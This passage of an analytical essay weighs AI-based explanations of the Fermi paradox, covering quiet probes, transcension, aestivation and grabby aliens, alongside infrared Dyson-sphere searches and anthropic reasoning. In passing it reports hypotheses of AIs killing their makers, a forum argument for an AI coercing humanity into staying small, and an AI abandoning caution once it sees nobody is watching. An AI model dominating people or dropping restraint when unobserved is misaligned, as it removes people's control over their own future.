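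Explanations of this kind may partly reflect the worries of their time. Charbonneau (2024), in *SETI, artificial intelligence, and existential projection*, describes how scientists at the first US–Soviet conference on extraterrestrial intelligence, in 1971, discussed whether AI might revolutionise or destroy our world. The Cold War may have encouraged astronomers to think about such threats. Dougan admits that his argument generalises from human beings, but says that explanations about nuclear war do too. He is right, but this is a reason to doubt both explanations, because one species' troubles are weak evidence of what would happen to 50 million others.

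### AI that gives up on glory

AI could also make a civilisation quiet without harming it. According to heise online's *Extraterrestrial Civilizations' Communication Undetectable for Too Short a Time?*, Garrett suggests that AI may speed up technology so much that civilisations send out signals like ours for only a few decades. If this detectable period (L) were 30 years, the average number of detectable civilisations at any time (N) would be 0.3, so most of the time there would be none to detect. But a civilisation that had stopped using radio could still expand.

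In an argument published in May 2026, the astrophysicist Sergey Popov suggests why advanced AI might not expand into space. Sergey Ivliev summarises it in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*. Popov argues that as civilisations become too complex for their biological leaders to manage, they hand more of their big decisions to AI. The AI decides rationally and drops projects that serve mainly prestige or romance. If those are the main reasons for settling the galaxy, it stays unsettled.

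This explanation does better on the universality test than those based on alien culture, because rationality might lead very different civilisations to the same decision. But rationality doesn't determine an AI's goals. If an AI's goal is to win glory for its makers, and settling the galaxy would achieve that, then it is rational for the AI to settle the galaxy as efficiently as possible.

Popov's explanation also requires that nobody has another strong reason to expand. As Bostrom argued, an AI with nobody to impress could still use more matter and energy. Even if 99.9% of 50 million civilisations cared only about glory, 50,000 would have other motives.

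### Small probes as backups

Ivliev agrees with Popov about prestige but thinks a rational AI would still want backups. His argument applies once a civilisation's machines can build, repair and launch other machines away from its home planet with little help from living beings. He guesses humanity is 50 to 200 years from this point. A civilisation confined to one planetary system could lose everything in a single disaster, so its AI would have reason to send probes to other stars, carrying archives, scientific instruments and perhaps genetic material or embryos. The probes would be hard to notice because they would be small, lie dormant for long periods and rarely send signals.

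According to Ivliev, sending backups is rational when

pV > c.

V is the value that a civilisation places on its survival and its knowledge, and p is the probability, over a billion years, of a disaster that would destroy it if it had no backups. The share of the civilisation's energy budget that the backups use is c. V is measured on the same scale, so V = 1 means that survival is worth the whole budget.

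A civilisation that used 10¹⁶ watts, about 500 times as much as humanity, would need only about one part in seven billion of its energy to launch one of Ivliev's 10 kg probes every year. When V is 1, launching them is worthwhile even if the chance of disaster is only one in a billion.

But the condition leaves out how well the backups work and what harm they could do. Let b be the share of the expected loss that they would prevent. Let h be the chance that they cause a disaster themselves, for instance by becoming rivals or leading hunters back to their maker. The condition then becomes

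(bp − h)V > c.

If p is 10% and b is one half, bp is 5%. With V = 1, the backups are worth having if h is 1% but not if h is 6%, and the energy they use hardly matters in either case. Whether an AI sends backups should therefore depend far more on how well it can control their copying than on how much energy a launch uses.

An AI that discounts the future by 10% a year would have no use for backups in other star systems, because at 1% of light speed a probe takes about 420 years to reach even the nearest star.

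Ivliev's condition has to hold for only one civilisation, because one would be enough to fill a large region with probes. This is a good argument against Popov, whose explanation fails if any civilisation expands. But it also counts against quiet probes as an explanation of the silence. If civilisations vary so much that some will always want backups, some should also want as much energy as they can get, and one of those could build industry visible from far away.

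### The civilisations that never arose

Quiet probes are one half of Ivliev's explanation, and the other is his claim that no old civilisation able to send them arose close enough to reach us. He considers three alternatives: such civilisations may spread much more thinly than he expects, their probes may be here but too hard to detect, or some universal social or ethical rule may forbid even quiet probes. He prefers his own explanation because it doesn't require many independent civilisations to behave alike. He suggests that the hard step may be building self-sustaining industry in space while keeping AI under control. Like Garrett, he thinks AI might destroy civilisations before they reach that point, but he also allows that life or intelligence may be rare.

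Press accounts tend to play down this half of the argument. Universe Today's *The Rise of Space AI Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2026) leads with the quiet probes and mentions the lack of earlier civilisations only near the end, as one of two possible reasons we have found no probes. The summary at the top of Live Science's *Superintelligent AI in space could explain the Fermi Paradox* suggests that aliens may have "outsourced" exploration to AI. Magyar Nemzet's *Idegenek* (2026) also presents the quiet mode as the central argument. One exception is Naked Science's *Парадокс Ферми связали с незаметной экспансией ИИ-цивилизаций*, which reports that the main filter may come after intelligence appears. A reader who saw only the probe argument could easily conclude that the galaxy is full of discreet aliens, whereas Ivliev thinks probably none ever came within reach of us.

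The two halves of his argument are also in tension, because the quieter the probes are, the less we can conclude from not having found any. Suppose we think it 50% likely that a small, inactive probe is somewhere in the Solar System, and that if it were there, we would have had a 1% chance of finding it by now. Not having found it lowers the probability only to 49.7%.

Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) points out that much of the Solar System is still unsearched. Researchers have begun using AI to search images of the Moon, and it has already identified debris from human missions. Ivliev recommends searching the asteroids and stable orbits as well, and accepts that a careful search of such places would test his idea far better than the lack of galaxy-sized engineering does. Until someone does that search, we have much better evidence against loud civilisations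 than against quiet ones.

### Turning inward

John Smart's transcension hypothesis, proposed in 2012, is that advanced civilisations turn inward, towards dense and efficient computing, instead of spreading outward. Computers that are close together can exchange signals faster. Light crosses a metre in about three billionths of a second but takes over four years to reach the nearest star, so an AI spread across that distance would think slowly if it had to wait over eight years for each reply from its distant part.

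This explains why an AI might do its thinking in one place, but not why it would leave the rest of the galaxy alone, since it could still send machines to bring back fuel or building material. Ivliev adds that an AI with nearly all its resources at home would benefit from a backup elsewhere. He argues that it would go without one only if it saw no risk of a local disaster or placed no value on its long-term survival. This goes a little too far, since an AI might also go without a backup because it didn't trust its copies. But that would explain why no aliens are seen only if nearly all such AIs distrusted their copies. Smart's title claims that sufficiently advanced civilisations "invariably" leave our universe, and the explanation requires behaviour almost that uniform.

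### Waiting for a colder universe

Sandberg, Armstrong and Milan Ćirković suggested in 2017 that old civilisations may be dormant. They called this the aestivation hypothesis, after the way some animals sleep through the summer. It relies on the physics of computing. A computer that erases one bit of information at temperature T gives off at least

kT ln 2

joules of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.4 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. The sky is now at about 2.7 K and cools as the universe expands. If this formula sets the limit, an AI could erase ten times as many bits with the same energy once the sky was ten times colder. An AI that wanted to do as much computing as possible, however late, would save its energy and wait.

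In 2019 Charles Bennett, Hanson and Jess Riedel replied that postponing computations has no particular advantage. A computer can get rid of a bit by moving it into something still orderly, such as a blank piece of memory, instead of heating the sky. One blank bit takes up one unwanted bit at any temperature, so an AI with a fixed supply of order can erase as many bits today as in the distant future.

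If they are right, an AI gains nothing by sleeping, and while it slept it could lose distant galaxies to cosmic expansion and nearer ones to a rival. Even an AI that expected to gain by waiting should therefore collect its resources and post guards before going to sleep, and we might see signs of both.

### AI that ignores biological life

An AI might be active nearby and have no interest in us. The post *Exponential Solitude*, on LessWrong, compares contact between civilisations at different levels of development to oysters trying to send a message to humans. Two civilisations are at the same level only briefly before one far surpasses the other. If two of them reach our level at random times within five billion years, the chance that they reach it less than a thousand years apart is about one in 2.5 million. Almost any AI we encountered would therefore be far more advanced than us, and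 might see no reason to communicate.

An alien AI's lack of interest in us could explain why it sends us no messages. It doesn't explain why we see no sign of the AI, since people ignore oysters without hiding from them. For that, the AI would also have to use few resources or stay far away.

### What each explanation requires

The table assumes that civilisations are common. If only a handful have ever arisen, all these explanations become easier to believe, but also less necessary.

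| Explanation | What it assumes about the AI's goals | Must it hold without exception? | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and its makers die together (Garrett) | Nothing, because the AI dies before it can pursue them | Yes | Working machines whose makers are dead |
| AI kills its makers but stays at home | It wants only what it can get there | Yes | Machine industry around several stars |
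| Machines stop when their makers die out (Dougan) | Machines have no goals of their own | Yes | Working machines whose makers are dead |
| Rational AI gives up expansion for prestige (Popov) | It has no other strong reason to expand | Yes | An alien probe, even a small one |
| AI sends only quiet probes (Ivliev) | It wants backups and knowledge, but not ever more energy | Not every civilisation has to send probes, but none may be loud | Waste heat from industry across a whole galaxy, or a thorough search of the Solar System that finds no probes |
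| No old civilisation of this kind arose near us (Ivliev) | Nothing | Yes, within the region that could reach us | An ancient alien probe in the Solar System |
| AI turns inward (Smart) | It wants fast computing and no backups or fuel from elsewhere | Yes | An alien probe, or mining around several stars |
| AI waits for a colder universe (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković) | It wants as much computing as possible, however late | Yes, unless the sleepers' guards stop everyone else | An old civilisation that is busy now |
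| AI ignores biological life | It has no interest in us and uses few resources nearby | Yes | A message to us from a much older civilisation |

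## What the empty sky tells us about advanced AI

Some people use the empty sky to predict what AI on Earth will do. If many aliens have built powerful AIs and none of those AIs has visibly spread through space, perhaps AIs rarely expand and ours won't either.

The argument needs four premises:

- Many other civilisations have built advanced AI, long enough ago and near enough for us to see the results.
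- If those AIs usually expanded, we would see signs of them.
- We see no signs.
- An AI built on Earth would behave like most of the others.

The forum post *Simulation-Aware Fermi Prior* argues that aggressive expansion is a losing strategy for an AI. People needed only about a century to get from primitive computers to the idea of AI, so the author finds it implausible that nobody else managed it in 13.8 billion years, yet we see no altered galaxies. Expanding aggressively might bring an AI into conflict with much older AIs, or provoke whoever is running our world as a simulation. The author wants developers to build this caution into AIs, so that the AIs protect people out of self-interest.

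But that century shows how quickly AI follows computers, not how often a planet produces anyone who builds computers. An AI could notice this too, so caution based on the argument might not last. The author raises a similar worry, that an AI might drop the caution as it gathered evidence that nobody was watching.

*The Fermi Paradox Implies Domination*, another forum post, argues that any civilisation needs enormous computing power before it can build industry visible across a galaxy, and that this computing power will produce AI first. It also argues that people would not choose to stay small for long. Since we see no such industry, the post reasons that unless humanity is first, something must stop civilisations at about our stage, most likely an AI strong enough to force them to stay small. It concludes that researchers should be sceptical of plans for AI that leaves people in charge,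 and should try to make the coercion humane.

A commenter objected that we don't see large AI civilisations either, so an AI's rule over its makers doesn't explain the silence. The reply was that one dominant AI could stick to a policy far more consistently than a whole population. That is plausible for a single AI, but it doesn't explain why AIs from thousands of civilisations would all choose to stay small, as the universality test requires.

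Even a sound argument from the empty sky would only tell us about whether AIs expand, not whether they kill people, because AIs that killed their makers and stayed at home would leave the sky just as empty.

### What astronomers have searched

The more thoroughly we have searched the sky, the more we can infer from finding nothing. If solar collectors surrounded nearly all of a galaxy's stars, the galaxy would be dim in visible light but very bright in the infrared, because the collectors would give off waste heat.

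*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III* (Griffith, Wright and colleagues, 2015) searched about 100,000 galaxies observed by the infrared space telescope WISE for signs that aliens were turning starlight into heat. It found none in which they could be converting more than 85% of the starlight, and only 50 bright enough in the infrared for the figure to exceed 50%. Dust also absorbs starlight and gives it off as heat, so these 50 are probably just dusty. The search could miss an AI that used a tenth of the light in a dusty galaxy, though even a few per cent would stand out in a galaxy without dust.

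If each galaxy were an independent test, finding no such AI in 100,000 galaxies would mean, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 3 in 100,000 have one. But an AI that could travel between galaxies would fill whole groups of them, so the number of independent tests is smaller. The search would miss quiet probes, although *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* argues that their absence near the Sun would also be informative.

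Project Hephaistos, led from Uppsala University, is a search for Dyson spheres around individual stars in our galaxy. Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024), in *Project Hephaistos*, started with about five million stars within 1,000 light years. They modelled how ordinary stars would look if a sphere captured at least a tenth of their light, and found about 11,000 stars that fitted one of the models. They then removed stars in dusty nebulae, faint detections and obvious blends of two objects. Seven candidates remained, all red dwarfs, which are small, cool stars.

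WISE can't separate objects that are very close together in the sky, so a galaxy far behind a star can make the star seem to give off extra heat. In *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates* (2024), Ren, Garrett and Siemion soon found radio sources close to three of the seven candidates, A, B and G. Their follow-up, *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidate G* (2025), showed that the source near G is the active core of a distant galaxy.

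Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, then checked the other six candidates and three newer ones. They compared each star's exact position with the centre of its infrared glow and searched deeper images for faint neighbours. Candidates B and C were clearly contaminated, and A, E and F showed weaker signs of contamination, but D looked clean.

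D was a false alarm as well. *Project Hephaistos* (Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues, 2026) reports James Webb Space Telescope observations of D and E that found a distant galaxy about one arcsecond (1/3,600 of a degree) from each star. A Dyson sphere would have been less than a hundredth of an arcsecond across, too small for the telescope to separate from its star. Of the original seven, only A and F still lack a clear explanation.

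Suazo and colleagues underestimated how many false alarms background galaxies would cause because of a selection effect. About 1.2 stars in 100,000 should have a galaxy almost directly behind them that could mimic the signal. They applied that rate to the roughly 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at the longer infrared wavelengths, and got two or three false alarms. But some stars may be in that group only because a galaxy behind them supplied the infrared light. Applying the rate to all five million stars in the search gives about 60 false alarms, though other checks would have removed many of these. Zackrisson and colleagues think background galaxies could explain all seven candidates.

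The search of nearby stars mainly tests for AIs that stay at their home star, since one that had filled the galaxy would already be here. It is a weak test even for those, because five million stars are about one in 20,000 of those in the galaxy. If a thousand AIs had each surrounded their own star, there would be about a 5% chance that the sample included any of them.

### How much silence should change our minds

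Even if any expanding AI would be visible to us, we might learn little about AI from the empty sky, because there may never have been anyone else to build one.

Let a be the probability that there have been no other civilisations, and suppose that otherwise there have been 1,000. If each has an independent chance q of producing a visible expander, then

P(silence) = a + (1 − a)(1 − q)^1000.

Suppose a is 50%. If half of all civilisations produce an expander, the chance of silence is almost exactly 0.50, since 1,000 civilisations would almost certainly include one. If only one in 1,000 does, the chance of silence is 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.37 ≈ 0.68, where 0.37 is the chance that none of the 1,000 produces an expander. Silence is therefore only about 1.4 times as likely if expansion is rare. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should now put the chance that expansion is rare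 at 58%.

| Chance that there was nobody else | Silence if half expand | Silence if 1 in 1,000 expands | Ratio | Chance that expansion is rare, up from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 37% | 37 | 97% |
| 10% | 10% | 43% | 4.3 | 81% |
| 50% | 50% | 68% | 1.4 | 58% |
| 90% | 90% | 94% | 1.04 | 51% |

The ratio cannot exceed 1/a, even if we compare frequent expansion with no expansion. With even odds that we are alone, silence can at most double the odds that AIs stay at home. Silence mostly raises the chance that we are alone, from 50% to about 84% in this example. It is strong evidence that AIs stay at home only for someone who was already nearly certain that others existed.

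Visible expansion might also be rare because few civilisations build powerful AI, rather than because AIs are contented. The rate q is the chance that a civilisation builds a powerful AI multiplied by the chance that the AI then expands visibly. If only one civilisation in 1,000 builds such an AI, but every such AI expands visibly, q is still one in 1,000. In that case, a civilisation about to build one should expect it to expand, even though the sky looks empty.

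### Why there may be nobody else

*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) argues that a 50% chance that we are alone is quite reasonable, even given the huge number of stars. According to the paper, it seems too high only because people put single best guesses into the Drake equation.

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" uses a toy example to show how single best guesses can make an empty galaxy seem almost impossible. Suppose nine factors multiply together to give the chance that a star produces a civilisation, and all we know about each factor is that it lies between 0 and 0.2. If we use the middle value of 0.1 for all nine, the chance is one in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it has none is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But if we draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the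 time. The average is still 100 civilisations, but much of it comes from a few draws that produce very many.

They then repeat the exercise with ranges based on what scientists know about the real factors. The origin of life is by far the most uncertain factor, because it may have needed an extremely unlikely combination of molecules. They find a 52% chance that we are alone in our galaxy and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe, even though their estimate averages 27 million civilisations per galaxy.

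These figures do not take the silence into account. When it is included, the chance that we are alone is between 53% and 99.6% for the galaxy, and between 39% and 85% for the observable universe. The low figures are based only on the failure to find signals from about 1,000 stars. The high figures are based on the fact that nobody has settled our part of the galaxy.

When several factors could explain the silence, our estimate of the most uncertain one should change most. In these calculations, the silence lowers the middle estimate for how often life arises by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, but it lowers the middle estimate for how long civilisations last by a factor of about two at most. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the silence is only very weak evidence that humanity will soon die out. By the same reasoning, it is weak evidence about what AIs do.

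Much depends on how uncertain we are about the origin of life. Sandberg and colleagues model the number of times life starts per habitable planet as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a middle value of one and a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. This gives about a one-in-three chance that life starts on fewer than one planet in 10²⁰. With a standard deviation of five orders of magnitude, that chance would be about one in 30,000. The wide range is defensible because nobody knows how life began. Finding life on Mars that had started independently would narrow the range and, as Hanson argued, be bad news about our chances of getting through the steps still ahead.

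They also note that their conclusion could change if the chance of a civilisation becoming detectable were itself radically uncertain. Anyone who takes seriously the idea that practically every AI stays quiet has this uncertainty, so silence should raise the probability they give to quiet AIs as well as to rare life, within the limit of 1/a.

### Fast expanders and empty skies

There might also be many expanding AIs that we can't see yet. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) develops this idea in a model of "grabby" aliens, which could be biological or AIs. They spread at a constant speed, visibly change the space they occupy and stop only where they meet one another.

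They infer that such aliens exist because humanity seems to have appeared early. If advanced life needs n hard steps, each of which usually takes much longer than a planet stays habitable, the chance that all of them happen by time t grows roughly as tⁿ. With six steps, doubling the available time multiplies the chance by 64. About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, some around 2,000 times as long, so most advanced life should appear far in the future.

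Humanity seems to have arisen early compared with when most advanced life would be expected to appear. Hanson and colleagues suggest this is because grabby aliens, civilizations that expand and prevent others from arising in the space they take, will soon have taken all the room, so any civilization that arises independently must do so before then. Our earliness needs less explanation if planets around small, long-lived stars are uninhabitable. But even if no planet stays habitable for more than ten billion years, they estimate that we would still be among the earliest 11% or so without that deadline, assuming advanced life requires six hard steps (very unlikely evolutionary transitions).

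If grabby aliens are so common, it may seem odd that we don't see them. But light from an expander d light years away reaches us after d years, and an expander moving at a fraction s of light speed reaches us after d/s years. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, we could watch it coming for

d(1/s − 1) years.

An expander that starts a billion light years away would be visible for a billion years before it arrived if it travelled at half the speed of light, but for only ten million years if it travelled at 99% of the speed of light. If a fast expander were close enough to see, it would probably have arrived already, and we would not be here to look for it.

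We can work out how strong this effect is. An expander could itself have reached us by now from a fraction s³ of the places and times from which its light could have reached us. Suppose that an average of two expanders have started, independently, at places and times from which their light could have reached us.

| Speed of expansion | Chance that none has reached us | Chance that we see none, if none has reached us |
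|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 78% | 17% |
| 90% | 23% | 58% |
| 99% | 14% | 94% |

If expanders spread at 99% of light speed, people on a planet they had not reached would nearly always see an empty sky, even if expanders were common. We therefore might not see expanding AIs even if there were many of them. Hanson and colleagues infer from our empty sky that grabby aliens, if they exist, probably expand at more than half the speed of light. They estimate that such aliens already control 40–50% of the universe and could meet our descendants in 200 million to two billion years.

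This explains why we see nobody in distant galaxies. It doesn't explain why we see nobody nearby if the Milky Way has had many civilisations, because an expander from our own galaxy would have had plenty of time to get here. Assuming six hard steps, Hanson and colleagues calculate that quiet civilisations would have to outnumber grabby ones by more than 10,000 to one before we should expect even one other civilisation to have ever existed in our galaxy. So anyone who thinks AI on Earth has a good chance of spreading through space should expect to find no aliens nearby, living or dead.

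### Reasoning from our own existence

Some philosophers think we should consider a world with 1,000 other civilisations more likely because it contains more people who might wonder about the sky. The reasoning so far has not made this adjustment. In one thought experiment, somebody tosses a fair coin and creates one person if it lands heads, or 1,000 people in identical rooms if it lands tails. You wake up in such a room. According to the self-indication assumption, tails is now 1,000 times as likely as heads, because it puts 1,000 times as many people in your situation.

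In 2010 Katja Grace used this assumption to argue that the Great Filter is probably ahead of us. The sky would be empty whether the filter is behind us or ahead, but far more people reach our position if it is ahead, so the assumption strongly favours a filter ahead of us.

The effect on the earlier example is dramatic. A world with 1,000 other civilisations contains 1,001 at our stage, so it now gets 1,001 times the weight of a world that contains only us. If half of all civilisations expand, silence still practically requires that we are alone, which has a weight of 1. If one in 1,000 expands, the total weight is

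1 + 1,001 × 0.37 ≈ 369.

If we give extra weight to worlds where life is common, the silence favours rare expansion by about 369 to one instead of 1.4 to one. That extra weight also counts against the conclusion of Sandberg and colleagues.

Grace pointed out that an AI that took over the reachable universe would not be this filter. An AI could still be the filter if it stayed at home or died with its makers, as in Garrett's nuclear war scenario. On Grace's reasoning, which uses the self-indication assumption, we should therefore consider an expanding AI less likely than we otherwise would, and consider it more likely that something else will stop us.

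In Bostrom's best-known objection to the assumption, two theories of physics fit the evidence equally well, but one implies that the universe contains a trillion times as many people. Physicists are about to do a simple experiment to decide between them when a philosopher tells them not to bother, because the theory with more people is already a trillion times as likely. Even if the experiment favoured the smaller universe by a million to one, the philosopher would still bet on the larger one, which most people find absurd.

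Defenders of the self-indication assumption can point out that it leads to good bets. If the coin experiment were run many times and everyone guessed tails, about 999 of every 1,000 guesses would be right. The main rival view also has an awkward result. Under that view, we should reason as if we were a random sample of all the people who will ever live. That makes it unlikely that we are among the very first, which suggests that humanity will end fairly soon. The self-indication assumption cancels this argument, because a longer future contains more people.

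Philosophers have not settled the dispute, and the strength of the evidence changes by a factor of more than 200 depending on who is right. For now, it seems unwise to rely on the silence to predict what an AI will do.

### What further searches could tell us

In 2021 Jay Olson and Toby Ord used the self-indication assumption to work out what a survey for civilisations spreading between galaxies would imply about our own future. They asked how finding none, one or several should change our estimates of the chance that a civilisation like ours survives long enough to expand, and of the maximum speed at which it could travel. The assumption by itself makes both estimates more pessimistic, but they found that survey results, even finding none, can reverse part of this effect.

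The table of speeds shows how this can happen. Before we look at the sky, the assumption favours slow expansion, because slow expanders leave more planets free for people like us. The chance that none has reached us is 78% at half the speed of light and 14% at 99%, which favours the slower speed by about 5.4 to one. If none has reached us, the chance that we also see none in the sky is 17% at the slower speed and 94% at the faster one, which favours the faster speed by the same ratio. The two effects cancel exactly in this simple example.

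Finding an expanding civilisation would be better news about survival than finding the ruins of a dead one, since it would prove that somebody had survived. The survivor might be an AI that had killed its makers, however, and from a great distance we might be unable to tell it from a civilisation that was using AI.

Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, draws policy lessons from the possibility that alien AIs exist. He thinks any advanced aliens we meet will probably be AIs. They would threaten us, he argues, either because they feared us, as in the dark forest hypothesis, or because they wanted our resources before we could use them. He therefore recommends speeding up AI development as a precaution, keeping the economy growing until we can build general AI and expand into the galaxy, and working harder to solve the Fermi paradox.

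The case for speeding up AI is weak. Naudé's game assumes that aliens who detect us gain by striking and lose nothing, which makes striking their best move. He also suggests that the lack of evidence of alien AI may confirm the threat, but the absence of aliens would explain that lack at least as well.

Rushing to build AI would also do very little to protect us from aliens on the timescale that Hanson and colleagues estimate. If hostile aliens were certain to arrive within the next 200 million years, with every year equally likely, delaying AI by ten years would add at most a one-in-20-million chance that they arrive before we are ready. If research during those ten years made a takeover by our own AI one percentage point less likely, that reduction in risk would be 200,000 times as large as the added risk from aliens.

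Naudé's recommendation to study the Fermi paradox is much easier to defend, because searches can answer some of these questions at little risk. The Webb telescope needed less than two hours of exposure per star to show that candidates D and E were ordinary stars in front of distant galaxies.
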